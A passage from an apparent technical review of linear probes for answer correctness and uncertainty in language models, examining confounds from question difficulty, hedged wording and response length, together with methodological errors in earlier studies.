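Kirin included the correct option in the baseline, although nobody would know it for a new puzzle, because the hidden states already encode it after 48 tokens. On 155 wrong answers in the first set, a probe trained to predict the model's choice output the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model later chose only 17% of the time.

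The probe may still be detecting uncertainty even if its signal tracks difficulty, because deep proofs may make the model uncertain. If they do, the baseline accounts for some of the signal the researcher wanted to find, just as controlling for hedging removes some of it when uncertainty causes the hedging. Kirin therefore makes no claim about how much of the signal reflects difficulty.

Adding the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the answer begins, to the facts about the puzzle raised the AUROC by only 0.026, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.058. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, adding it to the prompt length and the number of solution steps gave a gain of 0.012, with an even wider interval. In these reasoning tasks, a few counts capture much of the difficulty. Trivia has no such short list, so it is harder to tell how much Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe adds beyond the difficulty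 of the question.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty exactly constant. The within-question AUROC is the share of such pairs in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counted as half. A classifier that detects only question difficulty gives both answers the same score, so in the example with 90% and 30% success rates, its AUROC falls from 0.81 overall to 0.50 within questions.

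In the second set of puzzles, Kirin's probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs from 43 puzzles (interval 64% to 83%). Token confidence and the facts about the puzzle reached 52%. When Kirin scored every answer in the set with a probe that had not been trained on its puzzle, the right answer scored higher in 71% of 237 pairs. In the first set, the figure was 68% of 209 pairs. So the probe detects something besides difficulty, at least on these puzzles.

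The probe seems to detect a sign that the model is about to reach a conclusion too soon. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest. It was given only the first 48 tokens, and almost all the conclusions came later, so it was not detecting the conclusions.

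The signal is real, but it can also be detected from the wording, without the hidden states. A classifier using weighted word counts from the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored the right answer higher in 75% of the 73 pairs, and in 76% of all 237, compared with the probe's 71%. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, did about as well as the probe.

The result has not clearly replicated elsewhere. On GSM8K, which Ouro-RLTT answers correctly about 95% of the time, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs (45% to 61%). On a sister model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs (46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance (50%), but they are also wide enough to allow for a modest signal.

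Once the model has finished several answers, agreement among them is an alternative to the early probe, because answers that agree are usually right. The probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the degree of agreement among the four answers, along with their length, confidence and puzzle features. It still carried some information beyond agreement alone. Among the 1,855 answers that every other readable sample agreed with, the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, although only 36 of these answers were wrong.

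One limitation of within-question comparison is that it can't evaluate a probe that reads the last token of the prompt. Every sampled answer follows the same prompt, so the hidden state at that token is identical for all of them, and the probe scores exactly 0.50 whatever it has learned. Reading before the answer rules out style and length, and comparing answers to the same question rules out topic and difficulty, but the two controls can't be combined.

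Second, the comparison removes some genuine uncertainty. If a model has never learned when a minor painter was born, it lacks that information on every attempt. A probe that detected this perfectly would give every answer to the question the same score, so it would also get 0.50. The test detects only signals that differ between attempts at the same question.

### Mistakes that distorted earlier results

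Kirin also describes errors in the preprint's earlier versions and in a previous paper on the same model. These errors are easy to make in any study of this kind.

In one case, Kirin built several examples from each source item and split them at random, so examples from the same item ended up in both the training and test data. As with the paired problems in SUM, the fix is to keep everything derived from one question on the same side of the split.

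Earlier versions also used the model's reasoning up to the line "FINAL ANSWER" and described the result as "strictly pre-answer". An audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe that reads this text may therefore be checking an answer the model has already stated, which is useful, rather than predicting whether the model will answer correctly.

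On GSM8K, Kirin tried to prevent this by cutting off the text where the correct number first appeared. But the label depends on the same number, so the cutoff point revealed information about the label.

Many labels were also wrong because Kirin had stopped each GSM8K answer after 224 tokens. Under that limit, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be read were correct. Under the original procedure, 747 of 2,400 answers were right but were labelled "wrong", many because they had reached the token limit. A probe trained on such labels can do well by predicting which solutions will be long.

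The last mistake made the comparison with the baseline meaningless. To test what the hidden states added, Kirin joined their 24,576 numbers to a few surface features and compressed the whole vector with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions that vary most. The surface features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" probe relied almost entirely on the hidden states. In the second set of puzzles, this method would have shown a gain of about 0.002 (0.683 minus 0.681) instead of 0.053. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the surface features solves the problem.

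### One correctness direction or one for each data set

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, argue that a probe trained to predict correct answers on one set of questions usually doesn't work on others. They trained a separate logistic regression on each of 16 data sets covering facts, science, common sense, mathematics and code. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the best layer were 58% to 76% accurate on new questions from the same data set, where guessing would give 50%. On other data sets, most of the probes were close to guessing. If models represented whether they will answer correctly in a single way, the probes should have worked across data sets.

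The directions were also nearly at right angles to one another. But probes transferred well among three sets of mathematics problems, and often among sets of factual questions. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several distinct types of uncertainty.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on their narrower sets. The directions from those sets were mostly close to orthogonal, but the cities and birth years directions were closer to each other and to the TriviaQA direction. The TriviaQA direction transferred best, probably because TriviaQA's questions are too varied for any single shortcut to work on all of them.

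Orthogonal probe directions are weak evidence for separate types of uncertainty, because two noisy estimates of the same direction can also be almost orthogonal. Suppose two probes estimate the true direction u with random errors, so that w₁ = u + n₁ and w₂ = u + n₂. If each error is three times as long as u, and the errors are unrelated to u and to each other, the cosine of the angle between the probes is about 1 / (1 + 3²) = 0.1.

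Kirin found a milder version of this in probes that rank finished answers. At layer 16, the probes trained on the model's first and fourth passes had a cosine similarity of only 0.55. Yet on first-pass hidden states, the fourth-pass probe was only 0.02 less accurate than the first-pass probe.

A misplaced threshold, unlike random error, can explain why a probe works on new questions from its own data set but fails on another data set. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy with the original threshold, which can be misleading. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results for Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA direction ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but classifying them with the TriviaQA threshold gave an accuracy of 50.0%. A probe trained on the city questions reached 77.4%. In some of the failures that Cohen and colleagues report, the probe may therefore have ranked the questions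 well and failed only because of the threshold.

The same doubt applies to Dubanowska and colleagues, whose logistic regression fell from an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD. Its AUROC almost always matches its recall averaged over the two classes, as it would if AUROC were computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. AUROC computed that way depends on the threshold. On SQuAD the detector's macro-average F1 was 0.33, which suggests that it gave most responses the same verdict. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind do not generalise, and they recommend looking for narrower, well-defined types of error. Their advice may be sound, but the fall to 0.51 doesn't establish that the detector's scores no longer ranked the responses well.

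Srey and colleagues measured transfer by the AUROC of the probes' scores, so a misplaced threshold can't account for their results. They grouped seven data sets into open questions, yes/no questions and multiple choice. Across five models, probes on the last token's hidden state averaged 0.82 when tested on the data set they were trained on. For Qwen-3-8B, which has the most detailed transfer results, such probes scored 0.79 on a different data set of the same type and 0.60 on a different type. So a direction can transfer much better to new questions in the same answer format than to a different format.

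This could mean that models represent correctness differently for each format. The read-out position could also explain it, since the last token of a response might be part of a name when the question is open, "yes" or "no" when it asks about a factual claim, and a letter when it is multiple choice.

A probe's score also depends on the topic, even when the format stays fixed. Srey and colleagues trained a probe on 256 claims from biographies that Qwen-3-8B wrote. It scored 0.78 on other claims from the same set of biographies, but averaged only 0.62 over eight further sets, which included claims about books, cities, films and other people.

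A much simpler probe, which used only three numbers per answer, kept most of its accuracy across formats. Two of the numbers describe how much the hidden state varies from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of the model's output probabilities. The probe averaged 0.76 within data sets and scored 0.75 on a different type of question. The second figure should be treated with some caution, because one of the layer measures, used alone, scored higher on unfamiliar question types (0.66) than within data sets (0.53). Srey and colleagues attribute such gains to unstable fits. Still, the result suggests that some information about correctness is common to all three formats, and that a probe with thousands of weights tends to rely on local cues instead.

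Many of those local cues may come from difficulty. A person's fame predicts whether a model knows their birth year, the number of steps predicts whether it solves a word problem, and a probe trained on either set will learn the cue that works on that set. The two probes would then find different directions even if the model had a single representation of its own confidence. Cohen and colleagues' "types of uncertainty" could therefore partly reflect different kinds of difficulty.

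Testing whether a probe transfers to right and wrong answers to the same question would remove those cues, but it requires several labelled answers per question. Moreno Cencerrado, Cohen, Srey and their colleagues trained their correctness probes on only one answer per question.

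## Hedged wording and the model's own uncertainty

A correctness probe can rely on the difficulty of the question or on doubtful wording in the answer. Hedging and uncertainty often go together, but a model can hedge on an answer it would give every time, or state a guess flatly. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured hedging and uncertainty separately in the same models and found a direction in the hidden states that controls hedging.

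### Scoring an answer's wording

They define verbal uncertainty by an answer's effect on a listener:

verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(the claim is true | question, answer)

The probability is the one a listener would assign after reading the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has a higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth".

In practice, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, takes the place of the listener. Given a question and an answer, it scores the answer's decisiveness, the opposite of verbal uncertainty, from 0 to 1. Its instructions include scored examples about a television episode. An answer that begins "I think" scores 0.8, one that names two possible episodes scores 0.5, and "I don't know which episode you're referring to" scores 0. Ji and colleagues average the scores over several answers to each question.

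The method comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024). They checked a similar judge against a survey in which people had assigned probabilities to phrases such as "highly likely". They rewrote 100 answers to include these phrases, and the judge's average scores generally agreed with the survey probabilities.

On the verbal uncertainty scale, a refusal is the most extreme hedge. "I think it was Lyon" scores about 0.2, and "I don't know" scores 1. A direction that separates the two ends of the scale may therefore separate refusals from answers more than it separates hedged answers from plain ones.

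### From scores to a direction

Ji and colleagues put questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open (Natural Questions without the passages) to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models to answer in at most one sentence and to hedge if uncertain. They then ranked the questions by verbal uncertainty and took a group from each end of the ranking. At every layer, they took the mean hidden state at the last token of the question for each group, subtracted one mean from the other, and scaled the result to length 1.

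In the later experiments, the top group contains questions with a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9, and the bottom group contains those with at most 0.05. An answer with "I think" scores far below 0.9, so the top group probably consists mostly of questions the model refused to answer.

The two groups also contain different questions, so the direction may include whatever makes a question obscure. The direction comes from the last token of the question, before the model has written any hedges, so it can't reflect the hedges themselves, but it can also reflect a tendency to hedge or decline.

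### What steering changes

To test whether the direction affects wording, the researchers added a multiple of it to every token's hidden states in roughly the second half of the layers while the model answered. Adding the direction raised the verbal uncertainty of all three models' answers, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two collections.

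The same kind of judge had picked the training examples and scored the results, so both steps could have depended on some other feature of the text. Ji and colleagues therefore built a second direction from the similarity of each answer to stock phrases such as "Your guess is as good as mine". Adding this direction also raised the judge's scores.

They then used steering to make false answers less confident. When a detector flagged an answer as a likely hallucination, they added the direction in proportion to the gap between the model's semantic and verbal uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions that received a confident false answer fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, averaged over the three collections.

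Most of this change came from refusals, as one would expect from a direction built largely on refusals. After steering, Llama's refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and it gave hedged false answers to 3.4% of questions. Mistral's refusals rose from 7.8% to 21.2%, and it gave hedged false answers to 6.3% of questions. Qwen2.5 was the only model whose hedged false answers (8.5%) exceeded its rise in refusals (5.9 points).

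Some of the reduction would have come from any disturbance of the same size. On TriviaQA, random vectors lowered Llama's confident false answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the direction lowered them to 19.0%. The difference was larger on NQ-Open, where random vectors lowered them from 40.2% to 35.2% and the direction lowered them to 26.2%. The effect on wording was more specific to the direction. The average verbal uncertainty of wrong answers on NQ-Open rose from 0.37 to 0.54 with the direction and only to 0.38 with random vectors.

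### How far the two kinds of uncertainty agree

If models hedged exactly when their answers varied, verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy would rise and fall together. Ji and colleagues found these correlations between them before any steering:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
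| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The very low correlations for PopQA are partly an artefact of refusals. Llama 8B declined to answer 31% of the PopQA questions on every attempt, compared with 1.4% of the TriviaQA questions. When all ten answers to a question are refusals, they mean the same thing, so semantic entropy is zero even though verbal uncertainty is at its maximum. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral and Llama 70B refused about equally often on PopQA (15% and 14%) but had correlations of 0.15 and 0.59.

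Yona and colleagues excluded refusals and still found only a weak link between hedged wording and the model's own uncertainty. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by the share of 20 further answers that did not contradict it. The GPT and Gemini models they tested never hedged unless told to, however much their answers varied. When told to hedge, the models hedged on some answers they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging. On a measure of how faithfully hedging reflects confidence, always answering decisively scores 0.50, and the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.70.

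A direction can control how much a model hedges while its answers vary for other reasons. If a researcher labels hedged answers "uncertain" and plain ones "certain", the resulting probe may track tone, even if it is accurate on held-out answers. Directions built from words of doubt, as in the U-Space method, may also track tone.

### Using both to detect hallucinations

The mismatch is useful if a flat answer to a question on which the model wavers is especially likely to be false. Ji and colleagues gave a logistic regression two numbers per question, semantic and verbal uncertainty, and trained it to predict hallucinations. These are its AUROCs, averaged over the three smaller models:

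| Collection | Semantic only | Verbal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| PopQA | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Using both measures together beat using semantic uncertainty alone in all nine combinations of model and collection. The average gain over the better single measure in each combination was under 0.02.

Part of the gain may come from recognising refusals, which Ji and colleagues count as "not hallucinated". The gain over semantic uncertainty was largest on PopQA, where refusals were most common. They also trained a probe on Llama's hidden states to predict high verbal uncertainty, and used it alone to detect hallucinations. It scored 0.68 on TriviaQA and 0.36 on PopQA, so the relationship between verbal uncertainty and hallucination reversed, probably because high verbal uncertainty often accompanied a wrong answer on TriviaQA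 but usually accompanied a refusal on PopQA.

Linear probes can replace both measures and avoid the extra computation of sampling. When probes predicted the values from the last token of the question, Llama's combined AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.74 on TriviaQA and from 0.66 to 0.57 on NQ-Open, but hardly changed on PopQA.

### Features that produce "might" and "I don't know"

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested how general such a mechanism is, using short stories whose facts determine whether doubt is appropriate. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should answer that it is.

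Qwen3-4B handled every story of the second kind correctly. When the story did not settle the question, the model's answers were wrongly certain in 14% of cases if it answered in its own words, 27% if the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, and 80% if it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

They analysed the model with transcoders, networks that imitate its feed-forward blocks using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active in the open stories and pushed the next word towards "might" or "could". Switching off the top 20 reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, while switching off random features had no effect. Strengthening the 20 features corrected the model's answers to 32 of the 34 open stories where it had made a flat statement.

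The features also affected expressions they had not been chosen for. Strengthening them turned 30 of 82 mistaken answers into "I don't know". Strengthening them also raised accuracy on open stories from 64% to 71% in Chinese and from 44% to 57% in Italian. But it corrected only 1 of 241 wrong confidence ratings, because the model gave the top rating with a probability of about 0.95.

The transfer shows that the features do more than select English modal verbs, but it does not show that they represent uncertainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened the features only on open stories where the model's reply was wrongly certain, so any increase in hedging counted as an improvement. A stricter test would strengthen them on stories where only one box is left for the pencil. If the model then wrote that the pencil "might" be there, the features would be controlling tone.

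Their last experiment comes close to this, using questions about probable and improbable events, such as "Could someone eat soup using a bucket?" Strengthening the features made replies about both kinds of event less certain. The effect depends partly on content, because it grew with feature strength for improbable events but levelled off immediately for probable ones, where the most confident replies did not change.

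The model's errors were unhedged answers to open stories. In these cases, the uncertainty features accounted for 17% of total activation, compared with 30% in open stories that the model answered correctly. The features may follow the wording rather than the story, or the model may have misread the stories it got wrong and so had no uncertainty to represent.

### Doubt in written-out reasoning

Reasoning models express doubt far more often than other models, so hedged wording could be a larger problem for probes on their hidden states. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 models for several behaviours, including "uncertainty acknowledgment", defined as any expression of doubt, ambiguity or confusion, such as "I'm not sure". Depending on the test, it appeared in 25% to 85% of responses from models trained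 to reason at length and 4% to 28% of those from comparable models without that training.

They then trained logistic regression probes for this label on two versions of Qwen3-4B, keeping all responses to a question on the same side of the split. At the best of five read-out positions, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.71 for the reasoning version and 0.87 for the ordinary one.

Nyandwi and colleagues take such results as evidence that their labels are more than arbitrary surface labels. However, the hidden states come from text that contains the doubtful phrases, so a probe could reach these scores by detecting "I'm not sure". A count of such phrases would be the natural baseline.

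In the reasoning version, the expressed doubt that the probes detect also has little to do with correctness. In an experiment with eight attempts at each of 250 mathematics problems, the reasoning version's accuracy differed by only 0.6 percentage points between attempts with and without expressed doubt. The ordinary version was right 9 points less often when it expressed doubt. So even a perfect probe for expressed doubt would be almost useless for picking out the reasoning version's wrong attempts at a problem.

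### Crossing knowledge with wording

All these experiments leave tone and uncertainty at least partly entangled. To separate them, a researcher can vary them independently. The first step is to sample many answers to each question and keep two groups: questions the model answers correctly every time, and questions on which its answers vary. (Consistent errors such as "Sydney" belong in neither group.) The researcher then writes one of the model's own answers in two styles of equal length:

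| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Known: the capital of Japan | "The answer is simply Tokyo." | "The answer is possibly Tokyo." |
| Unknown: a minor painter's birthplace | "The answer is simply Lyon." | "The answer is possibly Lyon." |

The model processes each text, and the probe receives the hidden state at the end of the answer. Three tests give different results depending on what the probe detects. The first two rows give the AUROC for separating unknown from known questions, and the last row gives the share of answers whose hedged version scores higher, counting ties as half.

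| Test | Probe reads uncertainty | Probe reads tone | Hedge-word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on hedged unknown and plain known answers; test on plain unknown and hedged known ones | Near 1 | Near 0 | 0 |
| Train on known and unknown answers in plain wording; test on hedged ones | Near 1 | Near 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score the same answer in both styles, with the probe from the first test | Near 0.5 | Near 1 | 1 |

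The hidden states may still contain an uncertainty signal when a probe fails the first test. In the earlier toy example, where uncertainty adds 1 to the first entry and hedging adds 3 to the second, the difference of means from this training set is (1, 3). This direction gives a score of 1 to a plain unknown answer and 9 to a hedged known answer, so the AUROC is 0, even though the first entry alone would separate the groups perfectly.

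The second test can detect that signal because the wording is constant during training. The result should be reported as an AUROC, since a hedge may shift all the scores past the threshold. If the probe works on new plain answers but not on hedged ones, the model may encode uncertainty differently in the two styles.

Rewriting answers can't test a direction like Ji and colleagues', which is read from the last token of the question. To test such a direction, the researcher has to put the instruction to hedge or be plain before the question. The design also doesn't control for question difficulty. A probe that tracks how famous the subject is would pass the first two tests and score near 0.5 on the third, just like a probe that tracks uncertainty, unless the researcher again uses questions that one model knows and another doesn't.

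### Counting hedges

The hedge-word count in the last column is a text-only baseline with one feature. Ji and colleagues mention an early version by Tomani and colleagues that used a fixed list of words. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead has a language model extract phrases such as "I could be mistaken", which a list might miss.

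Hedged wording may be a weak baseline for predicting errors in ordinary answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Without being told to hedge, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and a three-level rating of the wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to the full ones (27% and 22%).

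In data like these, a correctness probe that scores 0.75 must be using something besides hedges. A probe is more likely to pick up tone when researchers ask the model to hedge and then train the probe on the extremes, as Ji and colleagues did.

### Studies that run part of the design

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, put each question to a model under 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence, and recorded the percentage the model stated. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the low-confidence runs from that of the high-confidence runs, then averaged these differences over questions to get a single direction. Topic and difficulty cancel because both sets of runs use the same question. The prompt framing differs between the two sets, so the direction can also reflect the wording of the instructions,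 although Miao and Ungar write that framing cancels too.

The researchers trained a separate probe, on a prompt that did not mention confidence, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rate. The probe's weight vector was almost at right angles to that of a probe for stated confidence, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model represents its stated confidence separately from its chance of answering correctly.

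Noise alone could make these probes nearly orthogonal, as with Cohen and colleagues' directions, and the two probes also used different prompts. With differences of means from a single prompt, the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also solved the problem. The accuracy probe still needs to be tested on the same questions under all 11 framings. Their experiments also use stated percentages, which may not work like hedged prose.

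*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigns a hedged, neutral or confident tone to explanations with and without errors, so that tone does not depend on correctness. It also checks that the edits do not change the explanations' length. However, it studies human readers rather than probes. No published study appears to combine these controls and test a probe across styles.

### When a hedge is a faithful report

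Models sometimes hedge because they are uncertain, so hedged wording is not always just a matter of tone. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped answers by the phrase a model used to express confidence or doubt about a claim from its own knowledge. A Qwen model was right 80% of the time when it used "I am confident" or "certainly", 42% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28% with "not sure" or "possibly". Accuracy followed the same order for a Llama model. But 67% of the Qwen model's answers contained no such phrase, and those were right 59% of the time.

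Hedging can also be a convention of the genre a model learned from. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) notes that Classical Chinese texts use "This foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy. The paper also reports a test of GPT-2 XL, an older model without instruction training. Invented history was much harder for the model to predict than real history, yet its answers expressed no more doubt on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

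A third possibility is that stated doubt reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran in which models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer or abstain. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct.

The crossed design doesn't depend on which of these accounts is right. The researcher assigns the wording, so a probe that detects uncertainty should pass even if the model's hedging normally matches its uncertainty.

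An assigned hedge might also make the model less certain. When Nyandwi and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 85% to 80% on one set of mathematics problems and from 58% to 46% on another. If a hedge changes the model's uncertainty, a probe's higher uncertainty score for the hedged version may be accurate. The researcher can check by stopping the text at "The answer is possibly" and sampling the next words many times, then doing the same after "The answer is simply". If the answers vary equally after both phrases, any difference in the probe's scores comes from the wording.

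## Response length

Hedging makes an answer longer, so a classifier that seems to detect doubtful wording may only be detecting length. Wrong answers are also often longer than right ones, and token count alone can predict errors about as well as some published detectors.

### How well length alone detects errors

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several detectors with three statistics based only on length. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA with five example answers in the prompt. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to grade one answer per question, and sampled ten more for the detectors that need them. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the three datasets.

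| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore (how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the sampled lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, average length beat every detector except semantic entropy. EigenScore may mostly measure length. Its correlation with length was 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral, so length accounts for 68% to 80% of its variance.

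The comparison somewhat favors length. Average length and the spread of lengths both need repeated sampling, so they take as much compute as semantic entropy. The spread also partly measures disagreement, because answers with different content usually differ in length. The judge also counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is usually a full sentence, while a correct answer may be a single name, so length could score well partly by detecting refusals.

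### When the grader is also biased by length

Many earlier studies graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer:

ROUGE-L = 2 × (longest shared word sequence) / (words in answer + words in reference)

A common rule counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.3. If the reference is "Neil Armstrong" and the model writes "The first person to walk on the surface of the Moon was Neil Armstrong", the score is 2 × 2 / (14 + 2) = 0.25, so the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. With a two-word reference, this happens to every correct answer of 12 words or more.

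A detector that gives long answers high scores will match these mistakes. When *The Illusion of Progress* tested Mistral on NQ-Open without example answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 against ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 against the judge's labels. (This is a drop of about 31%. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure.) Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

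In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) argue that if length affects both the grader and the uncertainty score, the score gets credit for detecting the grader's mistakes.

Suppose there are 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 20 in each group are actually wrong, so length is unrelated to correctness. The grader judges every short answer correctly but marks 15 of the 30 correct long answers as wrong. It therefore labels 35 long answers and 20 short ones as wrong.

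| Score | AUROC, true labels | AUROC, grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length (long or short) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A moderate detector, unrelated to length | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| A perfect detector | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Length now looks as good as a working detector. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Token count was competitive when the grader relied on overlap or similarity with the reference, but ranked last when the grader was insensitive to length.

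Even with exact-match grading, correctness labels can depend on response length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, Asaad Althoubi graded multiple-choice answers by their option letter and counted an answer as wrong if it matched no option. Gemma 3 12B gave such answers to 7% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, often by writing out a computed value instead of a letter. These unmatched answers tended to be longer, so some of length's apparent success at predicting correctness came from the grading rule. Kirin's 224-token limit had a similar effect because it caused long correct solutions to be graded as wrong.

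### Comparing answers of similar length

Reasoning models write a long trace of their working before they answer, which gives length more room to vary. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty scores on three such models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia). On every benchmark, the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one.

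To control for length, they sorted the responses by token count into ten equal-sized groups, separately for each model, benchmark and sampling run. They computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results, weighted by group size. The table shows averages over models and benchmarks.

| Score | All responses | Responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
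| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| U-Space directions alone | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| U-Lens (U-Space directions × mean token entropy) | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Without matching, length did about as well as most of the methods built to measure uncertainty. Its matched score is slightly above 0.5 because responses within a group still differ somewhat in length.

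TokUR adds small random changes to some of the model's weights and measures how much the token probabilities shift. It sums these shifts over the response, so longer responses almost automatically get higher scores. Nearly half of TokUR's margin over chance disappeared after matching. Semantic entropy lost only 0.018. It compares the meanings of ten final answers, so trace length does not enter the calculation.

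Feature-Gaps has the model process its own response twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. It subtracts one set of hidden states from the other and projects the difference onto a direction fitted on responses labelled for correctness. Its AUROC fell from 0.688, almost the same as that of response length, to 0.633. It therefore detects something besides length, but this could not be determined from its original score.

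Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The score for self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, fell from 0.678 to 0.561 in Gemma but rose from 0.608 to 0.624 in Magistral. A measure can score higher after length matching if differences in length had been lowering its score, for example because its value drops in long responses even when they are wrong.

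### What remains of a linear probe

Braun and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes to predict errors. For each benchmark, they fitted a logistic regression on 256 labelled responses and used 256 more to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights. The probe's input was the hidden state at the marker that ends the reasoning trace. They then tested each probe on the remaining responses from the same benchmark and on the three other benchmarks.

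| Model | Same benchmark, all | Same benchmark, matched | Other benchmarks, all | Other benchmarks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.649 | 0.591 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.792 | 0.756 | 0.659 | 0.616 |
| Magistral | 0.754 | 0.720 | 0.616 | 0.635 |

On its training benchmark, the probe lost less than 0.04 in each model. This is good evidence that probes for correctness do not depend mainly on length, at least when they read a single fixed position. They may still depend on the topic or difficulty of the question, since matching on length does not control for either.

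Length mattered more in some of the transfer tests. In Gemma, a probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.711 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.461 among responses of similar length, so all of the apparent transfer came from comparing long responses with short ones. Controlling for length had the opposite effect in Magistral, where a probe trained on Omni-MATH appeared to fail on TriviaQA with a score of 0.465 but scored 0.621 among responses of similar length. These results come from a single sampling run, so small differences between them may be noise.

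### Directions built from words of doubt

The U-Space directions need no correctness labels. Braun and colleagues built them from published lists of 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty, keeping only single-token words. They sorted the words into four categories: ambiguity ("unclear"), missing information ("unexplained"), conflicting evidence ("contradictory") and general doubt ("dubious").

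Each word already has a vector u that gives its score at the last layer, but at a middle layer the later layers have yet to transform the hidden state. Braun and colleagues account for this with a matrix J, the average effect of a small change at the middle layer on the final hidden states. The word's direction at the middle layer is then

g = Jᵀu

For each category, they averaged the directions of the doubt words, did the same for the certainty words, and subtracted:

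b = average g of doubt words − average g of certainty words

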